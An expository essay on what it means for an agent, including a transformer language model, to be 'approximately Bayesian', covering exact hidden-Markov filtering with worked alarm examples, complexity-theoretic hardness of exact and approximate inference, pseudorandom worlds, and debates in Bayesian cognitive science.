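# What "approximately Bayesian" can mean when exact belief updating is computationally intractable

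## The thesis and the exact belief update

Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical account of how a reasoner should revise its beliefs given new evidence. The reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Engineers use the rule to track things that no sensor measures directly, such as a robot's position in a building, and cognitive scientists use it to model perception and movement. In worlds with many interacting parts, the calculation is too long for any physical computer, so real agents can at best approximate it. Researchers who call an agent "approximately Bayesian" can mean different things.

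Much of the interest in the phrase "approximately Bayesian" comes from the familiar thesis that any agent that predicts its observations implicitly keeps a probability distribution over the hidden state of its world and updates it by Bayes' rule. The hidden state is the unobserved part of the world that produces the observations. royf (2012), in *The Bayesian Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented such a distribution as the ideal content of an agent's memory. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, applied the idea to transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. They argued that a network trained to predict the next token must also learn to update beliefs about whatever process generates the text. According to *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), optimal prediction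 of a simple hidden process "requires computing the Bayesian posterior belief distribution over latent states". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in control theory in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They showed that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, although these beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and the model behind them may be trivial.

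### Behaviour and mechanism

The thesis has two readings. On the behavioural reading, the agent's predictions match those of a Bayesian reasoner after every possible sequence of observations. On the mechanistic reading, the agent's internal state encodes the probability distribution, so someone who knew the encoding could read the probabilities off its memory, and each new observation updates the encoded distribution according to Bayes' rule.

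In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks with known Bayesian solutions. They compared the networks' outputs with those solutions, and separately tested whether the networks' internal states could stand in for the Bayesian ones. They describe the claim that the networks perform Bayesian updates "under the hood" as stronger than the claim that the outputs match.

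Philosophers of cognitive science make nearly the same distinction. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, distinguish black-box models, which relate inputs to outputs, from mechanistic models of the processes in between. They also warn against treating a black-box model as a useful fiction, since it may explain behaviour without describing the mechanism. So the behavioural reading is still a substantive claim, but it covers only behaviour and not the processes that produce it.

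### The exact filter

Both readings require a specific Bayesian reasoner to compare the agent with, and a hidden Markov model provides one. In this model, the next hidden state depends only on the current one, and each observation depends only on the current hidden state. The model consists of a prior over the starting state, a table of transition probabilities and a table of observation probabilities. An agent is or isn't Bayesian relative to this reference model.

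The format covers a wide range of cases. If the agent does not know some feature of its world, that feature can become part of the hidden state, as wind speed does in royf's example of a rover on Mars. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model can represent any set of token sequences if it can have infinitely many states.

The belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far, and the exact filter is the procedure that keeps it up to date without error. Each update has two parts, which *Why would belief states have a fractal structure*, an explainer prompted by the transformer results, sets out in the following order. Let *b*(*h*) be the probability that the current hidden state is *h*, before the current observation arrives. When observation *o* comes in, the filter weights each state by the likelihood of *o* and normalises:

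$$b^{+}(h)=\frac{P(o\mid h)\,b(h)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{h}P(o\mid h)\,b(h)$$

Then time moves on, and the filter applies the transition probabilities:

$$b'(h')=\sum_{h}P(h'\mid h)\,b^{+}(h)$$

Only the first part is Bayes' rule; the second accounts for any change in the world in the meantime. The normaliser *Z* is also the filter's predicted probability of *o*, so the update produces predictions as a by-product. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) identifies this procedure with the Bayes filter in engineering and the forward algorithm for hidden Markov models. Some textbooks start the cycle at the transition, which changes only the point at which one reads off the belief.

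Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty and stays in the same condition from one step to the next with probability 0.9. An alarm goes off with probability 0.2 if the machine is sound and 0.8 if it is faulty. If the odds start even and the alarm goes off, the weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for faulty and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for sound. Normalising gives a belief in a fault of 0.8. The transition to the next step lowers this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, because a faulty machine may have recovered and a sound one may have broken. The probability that the alarm goes off at the next step is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

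If that second alarm sounds, the belief rises to 0.919, the transition lowers it to 0.835, and the chance of a third alarm is 0.701. If the second step is silent, the belief drops to 0.416, the transition raises it to 0.433, and the chance of an alarm at the third step is 0.460. Every transition shrinks the belief's distance from one half by a fifth, so the effect of each alarm fades over time.

### Why the belief state is enough

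Once the current hidden state is fixed, the future of a hidden Markov model does not depend on the past. Averaging over the possible states gives

$$P(\text{future}\mid\text{past})=\sum_{h}P(\text{future}\mid h)\,P(h\mid\text{past})$$

and the past enters only through the last factor, which is the belief state. Two histories that lead to the same belief state therefore lead to the same predictions at every later step. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, put it in terms of a robot that has to find its way around: given a properly computed belief state, no further data about its past actions or observations would tell it anything more about where it is.

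Summaries that take less computation tend to lose information. Kaelbling and colleagues consider keeping only the most probable state and reject it as insufficient in general. For example, the machine's most probable state is "faulty" after one alarm and after two, but the chance of another alarm rises from 0.644 to 0.701.

Storing only the forecast for the next observation is not enough either. Shai and colleagues use a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. One who sees 1 then 0 thinks the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both observers give a 1 probability one half at the next step, but the first is certain that the digit after that will be 0, whereas the second gives a 0 there a probability of only one quarter. A predictor that stored only the one-step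 forecast would treat the two situations as the same and predict poorly a step later. Predicting the next token well at every step therefore requires information about the whole future.

A belief state can also contain more information than prediction requires. If two hidden states give rise to identical futures, the filter still divides its probability between them, even though no future observation can help distinguish them. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) therefore equates belief states with the minimal predictive summary only where the model has no such redundancy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses "belief state" more broadly, for any summary of the history that is sufficient for predicting the future, which includes the unprocessed list of past observations. The thesis needs the narrower definition, a distribution over hidden states, because under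 the broader one it amounts to little more than the claim that predictors retain information about the past.

### From exact prediction to belief

The behavioural reading supports the mechanistic one more than one might expect, provided the predictions are exact. Suppose an agent's memory is its only record of the past, and it assigns the correct probability to every continuation. Two histories that leave it with the same memory must then have the same future probabilities, so the memory contains everything about the past that matters for prediction. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem to this effect for recurrent networks. In the alarm example, the belief can be recovered from the output alone, because the forecast is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the belief in a fault. A forecast of 0.644 therefore implies a belief of 0.74.

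A system can carry the information in a belief state without computing Bayesian updates. For example, a device could store past observations and look up its forecast in a table, with 0.644 after an alarm, 0.356 after a silence, and further entries for longer histories. Its predictions would match the filter's exactly, and its memory would determine the belief state, but it would never multiply a prior by a likelihood. *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (Rescorla, 2024) gives the look-up table as a case of simulating Bayesian inference without implementing it. Shai and colleagues found belief states in the networks' activations, but they note that they did not directly test whether the networks use them to carry out Bayesian updates.

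The most precise version of the mechanistic reading does not close this gap. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask for a map from a system's internal states to distributions over a hidden variable. The map must be consistent: reading off the belief after the system has taken in an observation has to give the same answer as reading it off before and then applying Bayes' rule. A bare recorder of observations passes, since one can map each stored history to its posterior. All the Bayesian arithmetic then sits in the map, which the observer supplies. (With a free choice of reference model, trivial interpretations are always available too.)

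How a system responds to change may be better evidence that it is really updating. Changing one number in a filter for the machine, the chance of keeping its condition, from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the forecast after one alarm to 0.536 and shifts all the later forecasts to match. A table would need new entries row by row. Rescorla argues similarly about people, whose estimates often drift towards the statistics of a new environment even when they get almost no feedback. A shifting prior explains this drift, while a stored mapping from inputs to outputs gives no reason to expect it. The philosopher Ned Block, whom Rescorla is answering, objects that whatever simulates a prior might also simulate a change of prior. That is possible, but Rescorla seems right that the objection needs a worked-out rival model before it counts for much.

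### Measuring the distance

An approximate predictor's numbers differ from the exact filter's, and there are several ways to measure the difference. Log loss scores a single forecast. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The exact filter's forecast of 0.644 has a log loss of 0.635 bits if the alarm sounds and 1.490 bits if it does not. Expected log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, which is the main reason to think that training a predictor on log loss moves it towards Bayesian behaviour.

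KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution, *q*, when another, *p*, is true:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{o}p(o)\log_2\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With only two outcomes, it is the difference between the two alarm probabilities.

Two flawed predictors show how the measures behave. After a first alarm, one skips the transition step, keeps its belief at 0.8 and gives another alarm a probability of 0.68. The other ignores all observations and always gives an alarm a probability of 0.5, which is the correct long-run frequency.

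| Predictor | Forecast of an alarm | Log loss if it sounds (bits) | Log loss if silent (bits) | KL divergence from the exact filter (bits) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact filter | 0.644 | 0.635 | 1.490 | 0 | 0 |
| No transition step | 0.68 | 0.556 | 1.644 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Always one half | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.061 | 0.144 |

If the alarm sounds, the predictor that skips the transition scores better than the exact filter. But its average score is very slightly worse, so distinguishing the two by their scores would take a long run of observations.

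By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, computed with natural logarithms. For the constant predictor, this bound is 0.145 and the actual distance is 0.144. Total variation distance gives no such bound on KL divergence. A predictor that assigns zero probability to an event whose true probability is 0.01 has a total variation distance of only 0.01 but an infinite KL divergence.

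The size of the error also depends on whether one compares beliefs or forecasts. The constant predictor's forecast corresponds to a belief of 0.5 in a fault, which is 0.24 below the filter's 0.74, but the two forecasts differ by only 0.144. The gap between forecasts is smaller because the alarm is a noisy sign of the machine's condition.

### Three questions for any standard

The formal accounts of the mechanistic reading do not define "approximately". Virgo and colleagues expected consistency conditions for approximate filtering to exist but did not supply them, and a follow-up, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), explicitly excludes approximate inference. Yet the approximate thesis is already in use. *Echo of Bayes*, a study of agents that learn what to remember, hypothesizes that their learned memories implement approximate Bayesian inference. The evidence needed to confirm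 or refute this hypothesis depends on the standard of approximation.

Three questions help in judging a proposed standard. The first is whether it is attainable, meaning that some bounded agent can meet it on the models in question. A bounded agent's computing time and memory grow at most polynomially with the size of its problem. The second is whether the standard is discriminating, meaning that some possible predictors fail it. The third is whether meeting it shows that the agent updates beliefs.

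The answers can differ even for the machine. Suppose the standard is that forecasts must always stay within 0.25 of the exact filter's in total variation distance. Any agent that can do a little arithmetic can meet it. A predictor that always gives an alarm probability 0.9 fails at the first step, where the exact forecast is 0.5. But a predictor that ignores every observation and always gives 0.5 meets the standard forever, because the exact forecast stays between 0.277 and 0.723 even after an endless run of alarms or an endless silence.

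## Why exact filtering is intractable

For a single machine that is either sound or faulty, the belief state is one number. A factory with *k* such machines has 2^*k* hidden states, one for each combination of sound and faulty machines. Its belief state takes 2^*k* − 1 numbers, since the probabilities sum to one and the last follows from the others. That is about a billion numbers for 30 machines and around 10^90 for 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

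Updating the belief is even more demanding than storing it, because the transition step takes one multiplication for every pair of current and next states. That is 4^*k* multiplications per step, or about 10^18 for thirty machines. The exact filter's memory and time requirements therefore both grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014) points out.

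### Compact worlds without compact beliefs

The description of the factory need not grow this way. Suppose the machines stand in a row and each machine's next condition depends only on its current condition and those of its two neighbours. Eight probabilities per machine then describe all the transitions, or 240 for thirty machines. Engineers call this kind of description a dynamic Bayesian network. It consists of variables, arrows that show which variables directly influence which others from one step to the next, and a small probability table for each variable.

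Interactions between the machines generally destroy the independence that would keep the belief state compact, with one probability per machine. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) gives an example in which all the variables start out independent and only a few influence each other directly, yet by the third time step no independence is left among any of them. If the observer also receives evidence, two steps are enough. The follow-up, *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems* (Boyen and Koller, 1999), explains why: unless the system splits into parts that never interact, any two variables eventually have a common influence in their past. In the row of machines, the machines on either side of a third become correlated after one step because the middle one affects both. After *t* steps the correlations reach machines 2*t* places apart, so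 a row of 100 is fully correlated within 50 steps, barring coincidental cancellations.

Observations can correlate variables even faster. Suppose two machines are each independently faulty with probability 1/2, and a shared alarm sounds exactly when at least one is faulty. Once it sounds, three combinations remain, each with probability 1/3, so each machine is now faulty with probability 2/3. A filter that stored only each machine's fault probability and assumed independence would put the probability that both are faulty at 4/9 instead of 1/3.

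Combining small models has a similar effect. *Representation and De-interleaving of Mixtures of Hidden Markov Processes* (2024) deals with a single stream of symbols from several hidden Markov models, where the observer does not know which model produced each symbol. Ten four-state models are trivial to track separately, but the equivalent single model has 10 × 4^10 states, or about ten million.

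This shows only that writing out the whole belief state is infeasible, not that exact prediction is hard. An agent could instead keep a list of its past observations, which grows by only one entry per step, and compute each forecast when it needs it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the usual short explanation of why this would not help, which is that exact inference requires a sum or integral over a high-dimensional space. But some enormous sums have shortcuts. If the machines were independent, for example, a sum over all 2^*k* combinations would break up into *k* sums of two terms each. Proving that exact prediction is hard therefore requires an argument that no shortcut exists in general.

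### A forecast that counts solutions

A logical formula, such as "*x*₁ and (*x*₂ or *x*₃)", combines some number *n* of yes-or-no variables. An assignment gives each variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy this example, since *x*₁ must be true along with *x*₂, *x*₃ or both.

Any such formula can serve as the basis of a small world. The hidden state consists of an assignment *z*, which nature picks uniformly at random, and a fair coin *c*, and neither of them changes. At the first step the agent sees a light, which is on if *z* satisfies the formula or the coin shows heads. At the second step the agent sees the coin. (The hidden state also needs a step counter, so that each observation depends only on the current hidden state.)

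Let *p* be the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. If the coin shows heads, the light is certainly on. If it shows tails, the light is on with probability *p*. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{light on})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot p}=\frac{1}{1+p}$$

For the example formula, *p* is 3/8 and the probability of heads is 8/11, or 0.727. The light is on in 11 of the 16 equally likely hidden states, 8 with heads and 3 with tails.

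Conversely, anyone who knows the exact forecast *q* can recover the number of satisfying assignments as 2^*n* × (1/*q* − 1), which here is 8 × (11/8 − 1) = 3. So an agent that predicts the coin exactly has in effect counted the formula's solutions. With 100 variables, the formula and the description of its world might fit on a page, but there are about 10^30 assignments, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 40 trillion years to check them all. Cleverer methods are far faster on many formulas, but computer scientists do not expect any method to be fast on all of them.

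Complexity theory makes this expectation precise by sorting problems into classes, three of which correspond to questions about the coin. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which someone with the right evidence can quickly confirm a "yes". One example is whether any assignment satisfies a given formula, because a single satisfying assignment proves the answer is "yes". PP contains questions about whether more than half of the possible cases pass a quick check. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding problems of counting how many cases pass.

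| Question about the exact forecast of heads, given the light is on | Equivalent question about the formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Is it below 1? | Does any assignment satisfy it? | NP |
| Is it below 2/3? | Do more than half of the assignments satisfy it? | PP |
| What is its exact value? | How many assignments satisfy it? | #P |

Each of these questions about formulas is among the hardest in its class, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. The argument from the coin back to the formula is called a reduction. Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) explain in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* that if a fast solution to problem B would give a fast solution to problem A, and A is hard, then B must be hard too. This conclusion depends on A being hard, which for NP means assuming that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no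 problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The great majority of computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP.

Cooper (1990) was the first to prove that exact inference is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. His proof, in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, concerns ordinary Bayesian networks, which don't represent the passage of time. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) report in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that other researchers later showed some versions of the problem to be complete for PP or #P. Cozman and Mauá (2016), in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages*, describe the PP version as deciding whether a conditional probability exceeds a given threshold.

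A common proof builds the formula into the network, with one variable for each clause and one for the whole formula. The worked solutions for *DM825*, a machine learning course, use this construction to show that if *K* assignments satisfy the formula, the probability that it is true is *K*/2^*n*. That proof involves no evidence, whereas the fair coin puts the difficulty in the Bayesian update itself. Before the light comes on, the forecast for the coin is one half, which requires no computation. After that single observation, the forecast depends on the number of satisfying assignments. The light comes on at least half the time, so the difficulty does not depend on a rare observation.

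An agent that never states a probability faces the same difficulty if it has to make exactly the right choices. Suppose that after the light comes on, the agent can pay 2 for a bet that returns 3 if the coin shows heads. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of heads is above 2/3, so a correct choice reveals whether *p* is below or above one half. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proves a general result of this kind. Liu fixes the possible states, actions and payoffs, and gives the decision maker a short description of how the world generates signals. If P ≠ PP, a polynomial-time procedure can choose optimally after every signal only if some action is best in every state, in which case the signal is irrelevant. The proof takes two beliefs on either side of the point where the best action changes, and mixes them in proportions that depend on the fraction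 of satisfying assignments. The problem is hard even with only two possible signals.

The coin argument has two limits. First, it applies only to exact forecasts. In a world with 100 variables, one extra solution changes the forecast by less than 10^−30, so approximate forecasts need separate hardness results. Second, it concerns only the worst case. Hazła and colleagues note the same limit in their own theorem about people who infer each other's private information from their actions, and do not claim that the intractable cases are common or likely to arise.

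### When no algorithm exists

Exact filtering is always possible in principle for a hidden Markov model with finitely many states and symbols, though it may take a long time. With continuous observations, it can be impossible even in principle. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs a model that a computer can easily sample from but whose conditional probabilities no computer can calculate.

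Their construction picks a computer program at random from a numbered list and then generates a real number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time. Each digit is a fair coin flip, except that if the program halts at step *k*, the *k*th digit is 0 with probability 2/3. Generating the *k*th digit is easy because it only requires running the program for *k* steps and checking whether it halts on the last one.

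Suppose an observer sees the whole real number and wants to know which program produced it. Bayes' rule weights each program by the likelihood of the number, which is 1 if the program never halts and either 4/3 or 2/3 if it does. The exact posterior therefore determines whether each program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The normaliser *Z* alone also determines it, because after rescaling, its digits in base 5 are 3 for each program that never halts and 2 or 4 for each one that does.

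The obstacle depends on the observation being infinitely precise. Ackerman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, conditioning is computable if the observation is discrete or contains independent noise with a bounded, computable density. Most physical sensors have noise of roughly this kind, so for agents with digital or noisy senses, the uncomputability result matters less than the counting argument. Adding artificial noise to approximate the noiseless answer does not solve the problem, because no general procedure can determine how small the noise must be. In some cases, therefore, an agent could not compute what the exact filter would predict even with unlimited time.

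### Where exact filtering is cheap

Many useful models avoid these difficulties. The simplest have few hidden states. A robot locating itself among 1,000 squares on a map needs about a million multiplications per step, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The number of multiplications grows only with the square of the number of states, but it becomes too large to compute when each state is a combination of many variables. Even then, if the variables never interact and each has its own sensor, the agent can run a separate small filter for each.

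In the linear-Gaussian model, the hidden state consists of quantities such as positions and speeds that change linearly, with Gaussian noise in both the changes and the observations. If the initial belief is Gaussian, it stays Gaussian, and the Kalman filter updates it exactly. For thirty quantities, the filter stores 30 means and 465 variances and covariances, even if every quantity is correlated with every other. Correlation alone does not make a belief state large, because means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian. But this compact form is easily lost. If a vehicle switches unobserved between braking and cruising, for example, the belief state becomes a mixture with one Gaussian for each possible sequence of modes, up to 2^*t* after *t* steps. Boyen and Koller mention this exponential growth as a typical problem for models that combine discrete and continuous variables.

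Inference in Bayesian networks is also tractable if their treewidth is small. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. To find it, one groups the variables into overlapping clusters and joins the clusters into a tree, keeping the largest cluster as small as possible. The treewidth is the size of that largest cluster minus one. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) credits Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter with revealing its importance in 1988. The standard algorithm takes time exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Kwisthout and colleagues showed that small treewidth is also necessary for any efficient algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks. Under this hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, the time needed to decide whether a logical formula has a solution grows exponentially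 with the number of variables in the worst case.

Inference can still be easy in narrower families of networks for other reasons. Cozman and Mauá show, for instance, that it takes polynomial time, whatever the network's shape, if the only logical operation is "and" and the evidence and the question only concern variables being true.

Low treewidth helps less with filtering than with a single snapshot. At any one moment, the row of machines forms a chain, which has a treewidth of 1. Tracking the row over time adds a copy of it for every step, producing a grid whose treewidth grows with its shorter side. After enough steps, the shorter side is the number of machines, so the computation time for exact filtering grows exponentially with that number.

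### What remains of the exact thesis

If P ≠ NP, no bounded agent can predict exactly in every compactly described world when given the world's description. A bounded agent can still be exact in particular worlds. In the world of "*x*₁ and (*x*₂ or *x*₃)", an agent with the number 8/11 built in predicts the coin exactly after the light comes on, without doing any counting, because its builder already did it. An engineer can also build an exactly Bayesian agent by using a Kalman filter with a suitable model.

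Building the answers into the agent stops being practical if the formula is also part of the hidden state. Suppose the formula is chosen at random, and the first observations reveal it before the light comes on. The world's description stays short, but any formula of a given length can now come up, and an exact agent needs the right forecast for each one. A table of these forecasts would need exponentially many entries. No bounded agent can be exact across this family of worlds, even though the family contains only one world for each formula length.

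The word "implicitly" in the thesis does not avoid this problem, because the counting argument depends only on the agent's forecasts. It applies equally to an agent that keeps explicit probabilities and to one that has nothing resembling beliefs, so the behavioural reading fails on these worlds. The mechanistic reading also fails if decoding the agent's memory is limited to polynomial time, because anyone who could decode the exact belief state could use it to count the solutions. Without that limit, an agent that only records its observations still satisfies the mechanistic reading, but whoever decodes its memory has to do the counting.

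## Why approximation does not remove the difficulty by itself

Few people who call an agent Bayesian mean that its forecasts are exact, so a natural reply to the hardness results is that agents only approximate the exact filter. This reply works in the world with the fair coin. Once the light is on, the exact forecast of heads is 1/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. An agent can estimate *p* without an exact count by trying assignments at random and recording the fraction that satisfy the formula. With 40,000 tries, the estimate is within 0.01 of *p* more than 99.9% of the time, however many variables the formula has, and the error in the forecast is no larger than the error in the estimate.

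In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating a conditional probability is itself NP-hard in general. How much this matters for a given agent depends on what counts as a good approximation and on what the agent is likely to observe.

### Absolute and relative error

An estimate has an absolute error below ε if it differs from the true probability by less than ε, and a relative error below ε if it is too high or too low by a factor of less than 1 + ε. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of one in a thousand has a tiny absolute error but is too high by a factor of 1,000. Log loss is sensitive to relative error. If an event happens, a forecast of half its true probability adds one bit to the loss, however unlikely the event was.

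It also matters whether the agent has to take evidence into account. It does when computing a conditional probability, such as the chance of heads given that the light is on, but not when computing a marginal probability, such as the chance that the light will come on. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) surveys what computer scientists know about each combination.

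An agent can easily estimate a marginal probability to within a modest absolute error by simulating the model many times and counting how often the event occurs. Estimation becomes intractable only if the agent needs an error below about 1 in 2^*n* for a formula with *n* variables, since it could then round its answer to recover the number of solutions. Guaranteeing an estimate within a constant factor of the true probability is intractable, however large the factor. If a formula has no solution, the probability that a random assignment satisfies it is zero, and the only estimate within a constant factor of zero is zero. Any such estimate would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

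For conditional probabilities, even absolute error is hard to control. Dagum and Luby showed that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an absolute error of ε for any fixed ε below one half. Always answering "one half" already guarantees an error of at most one half, so their result rules out even a slightly better guarantee. Kwisthout points out that their proof uses only one observed variable and at most three direct influences on each variable. Randomisation does not remove the difficulty either. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that a fast randomised algorithm that gave good estimates with high probability would yield fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

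### A rare coin

A small change to the coin world is enough to defeat approximation. Suppose the coin shows heads with probability only 2^−2*n*, where *n* is again the number of variables in the formula. ("Heads" could stand for 2*n* fair flips that all land heads.) As before, the light is on if the hidden assignment satisfies the formula or the coin shows heads. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{light on})=\frac{2^{-2n}}{2^{-2n}+(1-2^{-2n})\,p}$$

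If the formula has no solution, *p* is zero and only heads can have turned on the light, so the probability of heads is 1. If the formula has a solution, *p* is at least 2^−*n*, which is far larger than 2^−2*n*. A solution is then a much more likely explanation of the light than heads, and the probability of heads is at most about 2^−*n*. For a formula with 100 variables, the numbers are roughly as follows.

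| Satisfying assignments | Probability that the light comes on | Probability of heads once it is on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10^−61 | 1 |
| One | 8 × 10^−31 | 8 × 10^−31 |
| Half of all assignments | 0.5 | 10^−60 |

Suppose an agent's forecast is always within 0.49 of the exact one. After the light comes on, the agent gives heads a probability above one half if the formula has no solution and below one half if it has one. The agent has therefore decided whether the formula has a solution, and that problem is NP-complete. An agent that only had to bet on the more probable side of the coin at even odds would also solve this problem.

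But the hard history is very improbable. If a 100-variable formula has no solution or only a few, the light will almost certainly never come on. If the formula has many solutions, the light comes on often, but then the agent can find a solution by trying a few assignments at random and conclude that the coin almost certainly shows tails. The reduction therefore rules out a bounded agent that is accurate after every possible history in every such world, but not one that is accurate after nearly every history it actually encounters, which is all most people would ask for.

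The reduction also depends on P ≠ NP, which is still an open question according to Computational Complexity's December blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). OpenAI has published a proof, formalised in the proof checker Lean, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, is false. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes the algorithm behind the proof, which counts the solutions of a standard class of formulas in subexponential time. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag relied on the hypothesis to show that efficient exact inference requires small treewidth, so their argument fails without it. Dagum and Luby's theorem assumes only P ≠ NP. A subexponential algorithm does not contradict that assumption, because its running time can still grow faster than any polynomial.

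### Observations that look random

In other worlds, almost every history is hard. A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. Stream ciphers stretch a secret key in this way and scramble a message with the resulting bits.

Suppose a pseudorandom generator is seeded with 256 bits chosen uniformly at random, and an agent watches its output one bit at a time for a million steps. This is a hidden Markov model whose hidden state is the generator's internal state. A fixed rule updates that state at each step, and each observation is one bit computed from it. The agent knows the short program that describes this world and lacks only the seed.

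The exact filter starts with equal probability on all 2^256 seeds and discards those inconsistent with the observed bits. The probabilities it assigns to each observed bit in turn multiply to the probability it initially assigned to the whole sequence, so its total log loss is minus the logarithm of that initial probability. Since the true seed starts with probability 2^−256 and produces the sequence with certainty, the total loss is at most 256 bits. At first, the loss is about one bit per step. After a few hundred steps, usually only the true seed remains, and the filter predicts every later bit with certainty.

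An efficient predictor almost always loses at least 999,900 bits in total on a million bits of the generator's output. To lose fewer on a million truly random bits, it would have to give the sequence that occurs more than 2^100 times the probability that uniform guessing gives it. Its probabilities for all possible sequences sum to one, so it can do this for fewer than one sequence in 2^100. If the same predictor lost fewer than 999,900 bits on the generator's output with any noticeable frequency, running it and adding up its losses would be an efficient test for telling the output from random bits. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no such test exists.

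| Predictor | Total log loss over a million bits |
|---|---|
| Exact filter | at most 256 |
| Any efficient predictor | almost certainly at least 999,900 |
| Always one half | 1,000,000 |

The gap is just as wide in total variation distance. Once the exact filter has identified the seed, all its forecasts are 0 or 1, and an efficient agent's forecasts differ from them by about one half on average. A constant forecast of one half does equally well, as in Dagum and Luby's theorem, but here the failure occurs on ordinary histories. (Whether an observer with limited computing power could find fault with the constant forecast is a separate matter.)

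Strictly speaking, searching for a seed of fixed length takes a constant amount of work, so a formal version of the argument lets the seed's length grow with the size of the problem. In practice, there are 2^256 possible 256-bit seeds, or about 10^77, and no computer could try that many.

The example needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. As of 2022, nobody had proved that they do (Quanta Magazine, *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography*), and a proof would also settle P versus NP. Still, most internet security depends on one-way functions. AI systems have recently found weaknesses in some encryption methods, but Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody has found a practical way to break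 RSA, one of the most widely used.

An "improbable history" can be improbable in two senses. With the rare coin, all the hard histories together have a negligible probability. Each particular 256-bit history from the generator is also improbable, with a probability of around 2^−256, but one of them must occur, and practically all of them are hard to continue.

### Approximation in models of the mind

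Cognitive scientists have argued about these results because many of their models describe perception, language learning or social reasoning as Bayesian inference. The models are often intractable, and a common response is that the brain uses an efficient approximation. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) replied in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that such claims of efficient approximation are mathematically unfounded and often provably wrong. They name Chater and colleagues and Sanborn and colleagues among the modellers who make these claims.

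One example is the task of finding the most probable explanation, which is the single most likely combination of hidden causes given the evidence. This task is NP-hard. An agent that settles for a less probable explanation still faces the difficulty, because it is also NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability is at least *q*, for any fixed *q* between 0 and 1.

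Modellers can answer that their approximate algorithms run fast and give good results. Kwisthout and colleagues accept this, but argue that the model covers every possible network of causes, while the modeller has tried the algorithm only on some of them, which may be easy cases. On their view, tractability comes from restricting the inputs. With suitable restrictions, exact inference is often tractable too, so approximation may contribute nothing to tractability.

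Another answer is that worst cases should not worry anyone who builds practical systems. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) argues that worst-case hardness does not invalidate research on speeding up inference in computer systems. That seems right, and Kwisthout and colleagues never deny it. But a modeller who gives this answer narrows the claim from "the brain approximates Bayesian inference" to "the brain approximates Bayesian inference in the environments it normally encounters", and then has to describe those environments.

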